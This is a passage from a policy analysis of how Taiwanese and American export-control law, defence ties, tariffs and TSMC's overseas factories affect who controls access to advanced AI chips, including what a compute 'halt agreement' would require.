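大纪元, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese government, puts the group's illegal gains at more than NT$670 million, or about NT$9 million for each server that got through. Even if Article 27 had applied, its maximum fine would have been a third of the gain on one server, so only prison would have been a serious deterrent.

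Critics blamed the ministry for leaving the gap open. The Economic Democracy Union, a Taiwanese campaign group, held three press conferences on the subject in the first half of 2026, according to 李 (2026), in *綠委偕民團再批經部未處理晶片走私制度漏洞 鍾佳濱：將提案修《貿易法》*. At an event with the group in June, Chung said he would propose an amendment to the Foreign Trade Act.

### Amending the Act or extending the list

Kung told the legislature on 17 June that the ministry had started work on changing the law, but he warned that the national security agencies, the science council and the finance ministry would all have to agree first, as CNA's *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴 經長：已著手修法會盡快處理* (2026) reported. In October he confirmed to Bloomberg that Taiwan would put AI servers and advanced chips on the control list. Once they are listed, sending them to China without a permit will be a crime under the existing Act, but Kung gave no date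 for the listing, according to 自由時報's *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026). The penalty would be up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, as Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* noted.

People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that it would apply to every customer in China and probably to chips above a certain processing power, as the American rules do. Kung linked the plan to the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART), which Taiwan signed with the United States in February 2026. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the ministry also intends to align its rules with the FDPR.

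Legislators from the ruling party wanted to go further and write the controls into the statute. Their proposed Article 13-2 would require a permit to export specified integrated circuits, key wafer materials, components and manufacturing equipment to China. Violations, including shipments through a third country or territory, would carry up to ten years in prison and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$10 million. These figures come from 俄羅斯衛星通訊社's *台灣討論擴大先進半導體對中國大陸出口管制* (2026), a Russian state media report that relays Taiwanese newspaper reports. The public broadcaster's account is consistent with it and adds that courts would have to confiscate the illegal gains.

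The legislature's economics committee held a public hearing on the proposal on 2 November. Lin Ching-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, argued that the proposal was unnecessary for its main purpose, because the ministry could publish a new list of high-tech goods for China under Article 13. Others said that a notice is more flexible and makes it easier to add items. Wang Guo-chen, of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, said that semiconductor supply chains were changing increasingly fast and that Taiwan needed rules that could respond more quickly. The trade administration said that the Act already let it announce controlled goods and areas, but that it was studying an extension and would respect the legislature's decision.

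Lin is right about the gap. Article 13 lets the ministry choose both the goods and the areas, and Article 27 sets the prison term. The ministry could therefore have closed the gap years before the Super Micro case.

But a notice cannot change the penalties in the Act. Given the profits in the Keelung case, confiscating gains is probably the best part of the proposal, because even the new maximum fine would take back little more than the gain on a single server. The rule on third places would also help, because Article 27 refers to goods "transported to restricted regions" and a defendant could argue that a shipment to Japan does not count. It would be sensible to issue the notice at once and amend the Act afterwards.

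The delay therefore looks political and commercial. Kung acknowledged in July that wider controls would affect the industry's interests. In June, officials had not decided how much of the American policy to adopt, and both governments still had to approve the details. Officials also expected an angry response from Beijing. On 28 October, China's Taiwan Affairs Office said attempts to suppress mainland technology companies were the real source of risk to the global semiconductor supply chain.

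On 6 December the ministry had still not acted. It said it was "reviewing supporting measures to expand export controls on advanced chips" but did not answer questions about what these would be (Hürriyet Daily News, *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*). In the same statement, it confirmed that several other cases of diverted servers were under judicial investigation (Stan, 2026, *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*). The ministry had also held 18 sessions that year to remind companies of the export rules.

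The ministry gave the public 60 days to comment on its 2025 revision of the lists. If it does the same for AI chips, the new controls could not start before February 2027.

### What a halt agreement would need from this law

Halt-conditioned supply would require Taiwan to treat countries differently depending on whether they had joined an agreement. The Foreign Trade Act has no such rule for AI chips, but it would allow one. One purpose of Article 13 is "to implement international cooperation and agreements", and the ministry could declare every country outside the agreement a restricted area for AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Exporting these goods there without a license would then be a crime.

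The permit regulations already have a small condition of this kind. A permit to export to a country that belongs to all four of the main export control groups can last two years instead of six months. This is only a convenience, since other countries can still buy, but it shows Taiwanese law can reward membership of a group that Taiwan itself has not joined. Similarly, Taiwan's entity list draws on Security Council lists, although Taiwan has no seat at the United Nations.

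The ministry could also act under Article 6, which lets it suspend exports to a whole country when an international agreement or "international cooperation" requires it. This would be useful if a country suddenly withdrew, since waiting through a 60-day comment period would give it time to stock up. But the legislature has to ratify the suspension, and Lai's party has not had a majority there since 2024. Anyone who violated the suspension would also face only the administrative penalties in Article 28. The ministry would probably do best to use Article 6 for the first weeks and Article 13 after that.

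Tracking the chips after they leave Taiwan would be much harder. A halt agreement would require this even for chips sold to its parties, the sales that Taiwan controls most loosely. Three-year permits can cover many buyers, and approved companies apparently need no permit to ship to the United States or Japan. Officials can ask an exporter where goods ended up, but the regulations create no register of individual chips and no right to inspect a data centre abroad. The regulations also allow a buyer to vouch for its own end use. In the Keelung case, neither NVIDIA nor Super Micro caught false statements about where the servers would go.

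The Keelung defendants also declared that the servers would stay in Taiwan, so they would need no export permit. In July the legislature's legal bureau recommended that controls apply at an earlier stage, to prevent exporters from routing goods through third places, according to 台灣大紀元's *防戰略性高科技貨品繞道出口 立院法制局：管制時點應提前* (2026). A halt agreement would need to go further and count the chips that actually stay in Taiwan.

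The Act regulates only goods that enter, leave or pass through Taiwan, so it would not stop a non-party from renting computing power in another country. It also has no equivalent of the FDPR, and a chip that TSMC makes and sells abroad would be under the host country's law. A quota on total chip exports would be easier to impose, because Article 16 allows quotas to implement an agreement. But the fine for breaking one is at most NT$300,000, less than the price of an H100.

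The planned controls could also conflict with the draft halt agreement, because Taiwan designed them to keep chips out of China, which would be an approved buyer under the agreement. The ministry could adjust the controls with a new notice. If the legislature had passed Article 13-2, Taiwan could still license the exports, but the permit requirement and the ten-year sentences would apply to China by name, whether or not it had joined the agreement.

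## What Taiwan and TSMC depend on the United States for

TSMC has refused to make advanced chips for Huawei since 2020 because of American law. Taiwan's own law did little to keep AI chips from China before the end of 2026. Taiwan also relies on the United States for weapons and for any chance of rescue in a war, and it sells more goods there than anywhere else.

Each of these dependencies gives Washington some power over a decision to withhold chips. Washington might be able to make TSMC turn away a customer the company would rather serve, or keep serving a customer that Taipei wants to cut off. Or it might only be able to influence the decision by making a refusal more or less harmful to Taiwan or TSMC.

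### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

A country's export law normally covers goods that leave its own territory. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) extends American controls to goods made elsewhere. For AI chips it has two conditions:

1. The chip is powerful enough to fall under American controls on advanced computing, and its maker used certain American technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology.
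2. The maker knows that the chip is going to a destination the rule covers.

Every advanced foundry meets the production part of the first condition. TSMC's factories use machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and its customers design chips with American software. Even the lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company, contain light sources made in San Diego.

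The second condition now excludes almost nothing. BIS's January 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule* set the destination as "any location worldwide". The rule also covered technology that a Chinese company develops for producing a wafer or die. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and rescinded most of it in November 2026, but kept the worldwide scope, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American law can therefore apply to an AI chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and sells to a Taiwanese buyer.

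This means the US government can require a licence for the sale, not that the sale is illegal. Most of TSMC's customers do not need a licence, but companies with headquarters in China do, even when they operate abroad. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), explained in June that the requirement also applies to any company whose ultimate parent is in China.

The United States can fine TSMC up to twice the value of an unlawful sale and stop American companies from supplying it with equipment, spare parts and software, though American officials cannot directly shut down a factory in Taiwan. Washington used this kind of power in May 2025, when it halted sales of chip design software to China for about five weeks. Later that year it withdrew the standing permission that let TSMC's older factory in Nanjing receive American equipment, and then replaced it with an annual licence. TSMC also earns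 about three-quarters of its revenue from customers in North America, which gives it another strong reason to comply.

American law can also allow sales. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that officials would deny licences to sell NVIDIA's H200 (a more capable relative of the H100) and similar chips to China. Officials now decide case by case. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that the United States has enough of the chip and that making more for China will not divert global foundry capacity. TSMC makes the H200, so the capacity condition is largely about how TSMC uses its factories. Taiwan's government has no formal role in these licensing decisions.

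American law can bar TSMC from supplying a customer, but Washington has no equivalent power to make it supply one. An export licence permits a sale but does not require it. The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of others, which could matter at TSMC's factories in Arizona, but it would not apply to those in Taiwan.

### Sophgo and the limits of company checks

An American order to refuse a customer works only if TSMC knows who the customer is. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a die made by TSMC, four years after American rules had cut Huawei off. TSMC matched the die to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

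Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that government officials had told the centre that there were more than two million dies and that Huawei had them all. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, uses two such dies, so they would be enough for about a million processors. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute a total of 1.12 million frontier chips to China.

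A foundry sees the circuit layout, knows who is paying, and can with some effort estimate how fast the chip will be. It doesn't see what happens after delivery, so a customer can pass the dies to someone else. With hindsight, a large AI processor ordered by a fairly small Chinese company was a warning sign. But TSMC earns money by accepting orders, while checking them thoroughly costs money and may lose a customer. The prospect of a fine is meant to give it a reason to check anyway. In April 2025 the press reported that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

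BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which covers foundries and the companies that package and test chips. Foundries previously had to judge whether a chip was powerful enough to need a licence. They must now presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a controlled data-centre chip, unless they can show otherwise. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes three ways to overcome the presumption: the US government has approved or authorised the chip's designer; the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and Macau, and attests to its characteristics; or an approved packaging company vouches for the chip.

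The last two allowed Chinese designers to keep ordering advanced chips without a licence if the chips had few enough transistors. The usual limit was 30 billion, whereas an H100 has 80 billion. But a buyer can connect many smaller processors, and a designer can split one large processor into several dies.

### The rules of November 2026

Pressure to close this route grew in 2026. At the end of May, BIS issued guidance on sales of finished AI chips to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. On 8 June, senators from both parties asked for similar limits on foundries, according to TechNews's *美跨黨派議員促川普政府，阻中國海外子公司向台積電下單 AI 晶片* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive in November, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. That executive had led Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting NVIDIA chips to China, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration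 moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), followed within days and took effect on 19 November. Its text refers to "super intelligence" only because a presidential order has substituted that term for "artificial intelligence", and the rule has nothing to do with a halt.

For chips made at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, the rule closes both routes that relied on a foundry's or packager's own check, as 이형두 (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper ETNews (*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다*). The rule applies to designers that are in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or whose ultimate parent is there, and to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. One aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia to order chips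 just below the transistor limit.

| Way to get an advanced logic chip from TSMC | For a Chinese designer before 19 November | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| The US government has approved or authorised the designer | No mainland Chinese company on the approved list | No change |
| TSMC checks and packages the chip itself | Open for chips below the limit | Closed |
| An approved packaging company checks the chip | Open for chips below the limit | Closed |
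| The US government grants a licence | Possible | Possible |

TSMC immediately halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained an American licence, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). Another source said some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until then. TSMC said publicly only that it would comply with the new rules as applicable and would not comment on market rumours.

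Affected Chinese designers can generally still use TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips don't use high-bandwidth memory or need advanced packaging. A designer could have a simple AI processor made this way, but it would be slower and use far more power than one made at 7 nanometres. Finished NVIDIA chips are covered by the separate licensing rules, so a Chinese company could in principle get a licence for an H200 while TSMC refused to make a weaker chip that the company had designed itself.

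The halt also affected non-Chinese companies. InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026) relayed a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC was delaying some foreign designers' orders while it checked them. Carmakers and consumer electronics companies still use many chips made at 14 and 16 nanometres. A designer without approved status can apply for it, but BIS (2026) set a deadline of 31 December. After that date, applicants may count as authorised for 180 days.

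The new rules would have caught an openly Chinese company such as Sophgo, but a European designer with hidden Chinese owners is harder to catch because the foundry still has to find out who owns it. TSMC's guidance therefore calls for closer checks on parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, including for orders placed through Taiwan or the United States. These checks still depend largely on what customers disclose, as they did with Sophgo.

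Unlike Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act, the rule also covers rented computing power. Suppliers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that already did so had 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, as Morrison Foerster explains. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its rated speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, these chips would reach the draft halt agreement's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 38 days. The threshold may be low enough to hold back frontier development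 in China, but it would be too high for a halt agreement.

BIS also warned that it would look for countries that "tolerate evasion". Those countries could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the American export control system. The warning did not name Taiwan, but Taiwan had not yet closed the gap in its own controls. American law binds TSMC directly, and such threats also put pressure on Taiwan's government.

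China blamed the United States. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised measures in response, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). This may suit Taiwan's government, which could truthfully say that it had not made the decision that cut Chinese companies off from TSMC's advanced processes.

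### What the United States has promised about Taiwan's defence

The United States has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan. It had one from 1955 until the start of 1980, when President Jimmy Carter ended the treaty after recognising the People's Republic of China. Congress replaced it with the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which is still the main legal basis for US relations with Taiwan.

Under the Taiwan Relations Act, the United States is to provide Taiwan with the defensive weapons and services it needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability". The president and Congress decide what Taiwan needs. American policy is also to maintain the capacity to resist force or coercion against Taiwan, and to regard any attempt to settle its future by non-peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, as a threat to peace in the western Pacific. If a threat arises, the president must promptly inform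 Congress, and the two decide on "appropriate action".

The Taiwan Relations Act requires the United States to keep the capacity to resist an attack on Taiwan, but not to use it. A president who condemned an invasion and imposed sanctions on China but sent no troops could still comply with the Act.

The Six Assurances, which President Ronald Reagan gave Taiwan in 1982, also stop short of a promise to fight. Reagan was then about to issue a joint statement with Beijing about reducing arms sales. He assured Taipei that the United States:

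1. had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales to Taiwan;
2. had not agreed to consult Beijing about those sales;
3. would not mediate between Taipei and Beijing;
4. had not agreed to revise the Taiwan Relations Act;
5. had not changed its position on sovereignty over Taiwan;
6. would not press Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing.

These are statements of policy. Congress has endorsed them in non-binding resolutions, but a president can depart from them without breaking any law.

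Washington has also generally declined to say whether it would fight for Taiwan, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. The policy is meant to deter both China, which has to allow for American intervention, and Taiwan, which can't count on that intervention if it declares formal independence. As president, Joe Biden said several times that American forces would defend Taiwan, and each time officials said the policy had not changed.

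Arms sales are the most concrete part of the relationship. After Washington approves a sale, Taiwan's legislature has to fund it and the manufacturer has to build the weapons, so delivery can take years. Taiwan ordered 66 F-16 fighters in 2019 and received the first in March 2025. Washington can therefore put pressure on Taiwan by delaying a sale, without refusing it or announcing a change of policy.

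### What the Trump administration has said and done

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and went back to ambiguity about whether the United States would defend Taiwan. Asked in February whether China would take Taiwan by force while he was president, he said he never comments on that. In August he said Xi Jinping had told him China would not invade during his presidency. Even if Xi did say this, it doesn't commit the United States to defend Taiwan, and it covers only Trump's time in office.

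US support for Taiwan was mixed in 2025. The Washington Post reported that Trump declined to approve more than $400 million in military aid for Taiwan that summer, during trade talks with China. After meeting Xi in South Korea in October, he said Taiwan had not come up. In December, his administration approved arms sales worth about $11 billion, the largest such package for Taiwan to date, including rocket launchers, howitzers, drones and anti-tank missiles.

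The administration's National Security Strategy, also from December 2025, made deterring a conflict over Taiwan a priority. It attributed Taiwan's importance partly to its dominance in semiconductors but mostly to its location, which separates Northeast Asia from Southeast Asia and gives access to the wider Pacific. If the document reflects how officials think, moving chip factories to America would weaken only the smaller of these two American reasons to defend Taiwan.

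Trump himself was less definite. In January 2026 he told The New York Times that what China did about Taiwan was up to Xi, but that he would be "very unhappy" about an attack. In February, when asked about further arms sales, he said he was talking to Xi about them. Those talks are hard to reconcile with the second of Reagan's assurances. Its wording covered only what the United States had agreed to in 1982, so the talks arguably did not violate it, but Taiwan had long understood it to mean that Beijing would have no say in the arms sales.

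When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Xi warned that mishandling Taiwan could bring the United States and China into conflict. Trump said afterwards that they had discussed arms sales to Taiwan in detail and that he had made no commitment either way. He called a further package, which the press put at about $14 billion, a useful bargaining chip with China. He also said he did not want anyone to declare independence and expect American forces to cross the Pacific to fight.

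This linked Taiwan's defence to American bargaining with China, though it did not repeal the Taiwan Relations Act or end arms sales. Chips are part of the same bargaining. Tang reported that the November chip rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year.

Taiwan's military dependence on the United States lets Washington press it either to supply chips to a country or to refuse them. If Taipei wanted to refuse chips to a country that the United States wanted supplied, no American law would prevent it, but Taiwan would be defying the only government likely to come to its aid, and Washington could delay a weapons sale without explanation. Taiwan might also agree to a refusal it disliked in the hope of better protection. It could not be sure of getting that protection, because Washington has never promised to fight for Taiwan and could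 not easily bind the next president to such a promise.

### Tariffs, investment and the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade

The United States took about 31% of Taiwan's exports in 2025, more than any other market. Servers and other AI equipment drove most of the growth. A tariff on these goods would hurt Taiwan, though American buyers would pay part of it, since they have few other suppliers.

Trump announced a 32% tariff on Taiwanese goods in April 2025 and reduced it to 20% in August. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan agreed on 15%. Taiwanese companies were to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government was to provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees. In the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART), signed on 12 February, Taiwan promised to remove or reduce nearly all its tariffs on American goods and to buy more American energy, aircraft and power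 equipment.

The United States had exempted semiconductors and many computers from the country-by-country tariffs, so the cut to 15% mattered less to the chip industry than it might seem. Chips instead come under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. The January deal offered companies relief from those tariffs if they built factories in the United States. While a company is building a factory, it can import up to two and a half times the planned capacity free of these duties. Once the factory is finished, the allowance falls to one and a half times its capacity, so a company has to keep building to keep the larger allowance. For a plant designed to make 40,000 wafers a month, the allowance would be 100,000 during construction and 60,000 afterwards.

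Eight days after the signing, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind the country-by-country tariffs did not authorise tariffs. This removed the original legal basis for the 15% rate, and the administration turned to other trade laws. The ruling left Section 232 intact, so the tariff threat that matters most to chipmakers remains.

The ART has been signed, but Taiwan's opposition-controlled legislature must approve it before it takes effect. The Trump administration has treated such agreements as not needing a vote in Congress, which makes them quicker to conclude but easier for a later president to drop.

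Taiwan's officials have treated the commitments as a reason to act. One result is the economy ministry's plan, which Chuang links to the ART, to align its export controls with the FDPR. Taiwan would keep more freedom if the ministry adopted each American change by a notice of its own, because it could still refuse a change, though refusing would have consequences. If Taiwanese law simply referred to the American lists, US officials would in effect decide what Taiwan controls.

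The United States has also asked to make half of the chips itself, which goes much further than tariff cuts and investment. In September 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told NewsNation that he had proposed a "50-50" split in production between the United States and Taiwan. He argued that this would serve Taiwan's own security, because if nearly all the chips came from an island close to China, the United States could not be sure of getting the ones it would need to defend the island.

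The argument has some force, because American weapons and communications need chips and a blockade would stop deliveries when they were most needed. But it only supports a secure American supply for military needs, which are far smaller than half of production. It also does not consider the possibility that the United States would have less reason to fight if it no longer needed Taiwan's chips. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said that her negotiators had never agreed to an even split and would not do so.

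In January 2026 Lutnick said the goal was to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, and he threatened 100% tariffs on companies that did not build there. Cheng replied in February that moving 40% was impossible. The ART went ahead anyway, so Taiwan could reject the most far-reaching American demand and still get a deal.

Commercial dependence lets Washington influence Taiwan's decisions but not dictate them. A tariff makes it expensive to defy Washington, but it doesn't make a sale illegal, as a licence requirement can. American companies would also share the cost of the tariff.

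### Whether Taiwan's leverage is really American

If leverage belongs to whoever can make a threat and withdraw it, the United States holds most of the leverage over China's access to TSMC. The best evidence is what happened in November 2026. A US rule took effect on a Thursday, and by the next day Reuters was reporting that TSMC had halted orders that were lawful at the start of the week. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Taiwan's legislature had been debating its own controls for months without passing any. A Chinese designer that wants its orders back has to ask for an American licence, so any concession China offered in return would go to Washington.

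Taiwan still has leverage over the United States. TSMC obeys American law because the United States could cripple it, but doing so would also stop most production of AI chips for American companies. The United States can credibly threaten to punish TSMC for breaking a rule about Chinese customers, since a fine would be enough and TSMC would lose little by complying. Its threats are far less credible as a way to force Taiwan to accept something it regards as a danger to its survival. American dependence on these chips probably helps explain why Cheng could reject the even split.

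The United States also needs Taiwan's police, prosecutors and customs officers, because American officials cannot conduct searches or make arrests in Taiwan. In the Super Micro case, Taiwanese authorities intercepted some of the servers and brought the charges. If they had not acted, more of the shipments would have reached China even though American law prohibited them. Taipei has reasons to be reluctant to enforce such restrictions. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) noted that Taiwanese leaders had expressed discomfort about restricting an industry that has made Taiwan's stock market the fifth largest in the world.

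The Sophgo case shows the limits of both governments' control over who gets TSMC's chips. US law barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, and TSMC did not want to break it. More than two million dies still reached Huawei because the US government, the Taiwanese government and TSMC all failed to find out in time who would use them.

Who holds the leverage depends on whether Washington and Taipei agree. If both want to deny chips to a country, TSMC is under orders from both, and Taiwan's authorities have reason to catch smugglers. If only Washington wants to, TSMC will still comply, but smuggling through Taiwan becomes easier. If only Taipei wants to, its economy ministry can require export permits and deny them, and TSMC would have to obey for chips leaving Taiwan. Washington could not legally block this, but it could raise tariffs or withhold weapons until Taipei gave in. Taiwan could probably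 sustain a refusal that Washington didn't care much about, but would be unlikely to sustain one that hurt American companies.

Washington already has most of the legal tools to make chip supply conditional on joining a halt. The FDPR covers AI chips from TSMC whatever their destination. The November rule also lets the commerce secretary, after consulting other officials, add to the list of five countries to which exports now need licences. If the United States joined a halt agreement, it could use that power to require licences for exports to non-parties and then refuse to grant them. It could also grant licences for exports to China if China joined. Taiwan would not have to initiate the policy, but how well the policy worked would depend on Taiwan's cooperation.

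If the United States did not join the agreement, Taiwan would have to treat it as a non-party and refuse to sell it chips, even though the United States arms Taiwan and buys most of what TSMC makes.

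## TSMC's factories abroad and what they do to Taiwan's position

A Taiwanese refusal to supply chips would hurt American companies less if TSMC could supply them from Arizona. TSMC has raised its planned investment there from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. Most of the planned factories haven't been built yet, and AI chips made at the one now running still have to be finished in Taiwan.

### What each site makes

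The first Arizona factory uses N4, a 4-nanometre refinement of TSMC's 5-nanometre generation. TSMC says the factory's yield is comparable to that of its factories in Taiwan. Apple is the largest customer, with more than 100 million chips coming from the site in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The factory also makes NVIDIA's Blackwell dies, which then go to Taiwan for packaging.

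| Site | Output in December 2026 | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first factory | 4 nm, since late 2024 | Continue |
| Arizona, second factory | None | 3 nm from the third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third factory | None | 2 nm and A16 by the end of the decade |
| Arizona, fourth and fifth factories | None | No production date |
| Arizona, first packaging plant | None | CoWoS before 2029 |
| Kumamoto, first factory | Image sensors and other specialty chips | More of the same |
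| Kumamoto, second factory | None | 3 nm in 2028 |
| Dresden | None | Chips for cars and industry |

TSMC finished the second Arizona building in 2025 and is still installing the machines. C.C. Wei said on the October 2026 earnings call that production there will start slightly earlier than planned, according to a transcript from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (*台积电法说会*, 2026). Even so, TSMC will have taken about two years to go from a finished building to volume production.

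TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona factory on 4 December 2026. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) reported the company's announcement that two campuses in Phoenix, covering 2,000 acres, will make chips on processes from 4 nanometres to A14, with packaging on site. TSMC gave no production date for the fifth factory or for A14 in Arizona. At the ceremony, President Trump put the investment at $365 billion, but GeekRadar reported that TSMC told Reuters it was still $265 billion.

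TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that the company had a plan for the $265 billion but no firm dates, because the pace would depend on the market and on customers' demand. TSMC had earlier planned six wafer factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. In July 2026 it added $100 billion, which Wei thought would probably pay for at least four more plants, counting wafer factories and packaging plants together. TSMC is also evaluating sites in Texas and discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip plant that Elon Musk intends to build, though Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any shared factory.

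Packaging is further behind. TSMC began work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) quoted TSMC executive Kevin Zhang as saying the goal was to have CoWoS and three-dimensional chip stacking there before 2029. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant nearby and hopes to start production in 2028.

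TSMC's second factory in Kumamoto, Japan, is the only other site abroad that will make advanced AI chips. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei left open which process it would use. By April he had chosen 3 nanometres, mainly because of demand for AI. The Dresden factory is a joint venture with the German companies Bosch and Infineon and the Dutch company NXP. The venture began preparing the site in August 2024, according to TSMC's *ESMC Breaks Ground on Dresden Fab* (2024). The factory's processes will be too old for advanced AI chips, as are those of TSMC's older factories in Nanjing, Shanghai and Washington State.

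### The N-2 rule

Taiwan's government tries to keep the newest processes at home. Under its N-2 rule, where N stands for the newest generation in Taiwan, TSMC's factories abroad should stay two generations behind.

Article 22 of the Statute for Industrial Innovation, which the legislature tightened in April 2025, requires companies to get the economy ministry's approval for large investments abroad. The ministry can refuse or attach conditions if an investment would harm national security or the economy. Electronics360's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025) reported that the government was also planning tighter controls on exports of process technology. Officials at first described a gap of one generation between TSMC's factories in Taiwan and those abroad, and by the end of 2025 they described a gap of two. They could presumably change it again without a vote in the legislature,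 because the statute doesn't name a process generation.

The ministry's Department of Investment Review applies the rule to each payment separately. In July 2026 it approved a transfer of $20 billion to TSMC's Arizona subsidiary for a wafer factory and a packaging plant (Han, *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*, 2026). Two weeks later TSMC announced the extra $100 billion. The cabinet responded that it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026).

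Since TSMC sends the money in instalments, Taipei can reconsider before each one. The maximum fine for investing without approval is NT$1 million (about $31,000), too little to deter TSMC. But the company depends on the government for land, water and electricity, so it is unlikely to defy Taipei openly.

Whether TSMC is complying with the rule depends on what officials count as a generation. TSMC treats 5 nanometres, 3 nanometres, 2 nanometres and A14 as full generations, and A16 as a member of the 2-nanometre family. By that count, TSMC will break the rule when its second Arizona factory starts making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, because the newest process in volume production in Taiwan will be only one generation ahead, at 2 nanometres. The gap will widen to two generations when A14 production starts in 2028.

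Officials could avoid the problem by counting A16 separately or by dating A14 from its trial production in 2027. Kumamoto's 3-nanometre factory fits the rule more easily because it is due to open in the year A14 is expected. Focus Taiwan reports that the government has approved the factory.

The later Arizona factories will be a harder test of the N-2 rule. TSMC has been starting a full generation about every three years, with 3 nanometres in late 2022, 2 nanometres in late 2025 and A14 due in 2028. If that pace continues, the next two generations will arrive around 2031 and 2034, and a strict N-2 rule would keep 2-nanometre production out of Arizona until the first arrives and A14 out until the second. TSMC aims to start 2-nanometre production there by the end of the decade, slightly earlier than the rule would allow. It has set no date for A14 in Arizona, so that plan does not necessarily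 conflict with the rule.

Officials will probably keep the rule in name and choose whichever count suits the factory they are reviewing. The department has not publicly refused TSMC an Arizona investment, and a refusal would be the first good evidence that the rule limits anything TSMC wants to do.

### The share of capacity abroad

In December 2026 TSMC had no leading-edge capacity (3 nanometres and below) outside Taiwan. In January 2026 the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, estimated that 85% of capacity at 5 nanometres and below would be in Taiwan and 15% in the United States in 2030, moving to 80% and 20% by 2036. On TSMC's July 2025 earnings call, Wei said he expected about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and below to be in Arizona once TSMC had completed its plan, then worth $165 billion. The two estimates can both be right, because Wei was describing a narrower set of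 processes and gave no completion date.

TSMC's construction plans support the lower figure for 2030. According to Wallstreetcn's transcript, the company intends to build 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next several years, so 28% to 32% of the new plants would be abroad. But Taiwan starts with all of TSMC's existing leading-edge capacity, and its capacity will grow sooner than capacity abroad. Wei expects annual capacity in the 2-nanometre family to more than double in 2027, and TSMC plans to open new 3-nanometre factories in Tainan in both 2027 and 2028. Kung made his estimate before the extra $100 billion, but little of that money is likely to have become working factories by 2030. An overseas share of 10% to 20% seems reasonable.

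### How much output would survive the loss of Taiwan

If a war or blockade stopped every factory in Taiwan, the scarcest of wafers, packaging and memory would limit how many AI processors the world could still make. This example assumes there is enough memory, since most memory factories are in South Korea, Japan and the United States.

A processor like NVIDIA's Blackwell has two very large dies. A wafer yields about 50 good dies of that size, enough for 25 processors. A CoWoS packaging wafer has room for about 15 of these processors.

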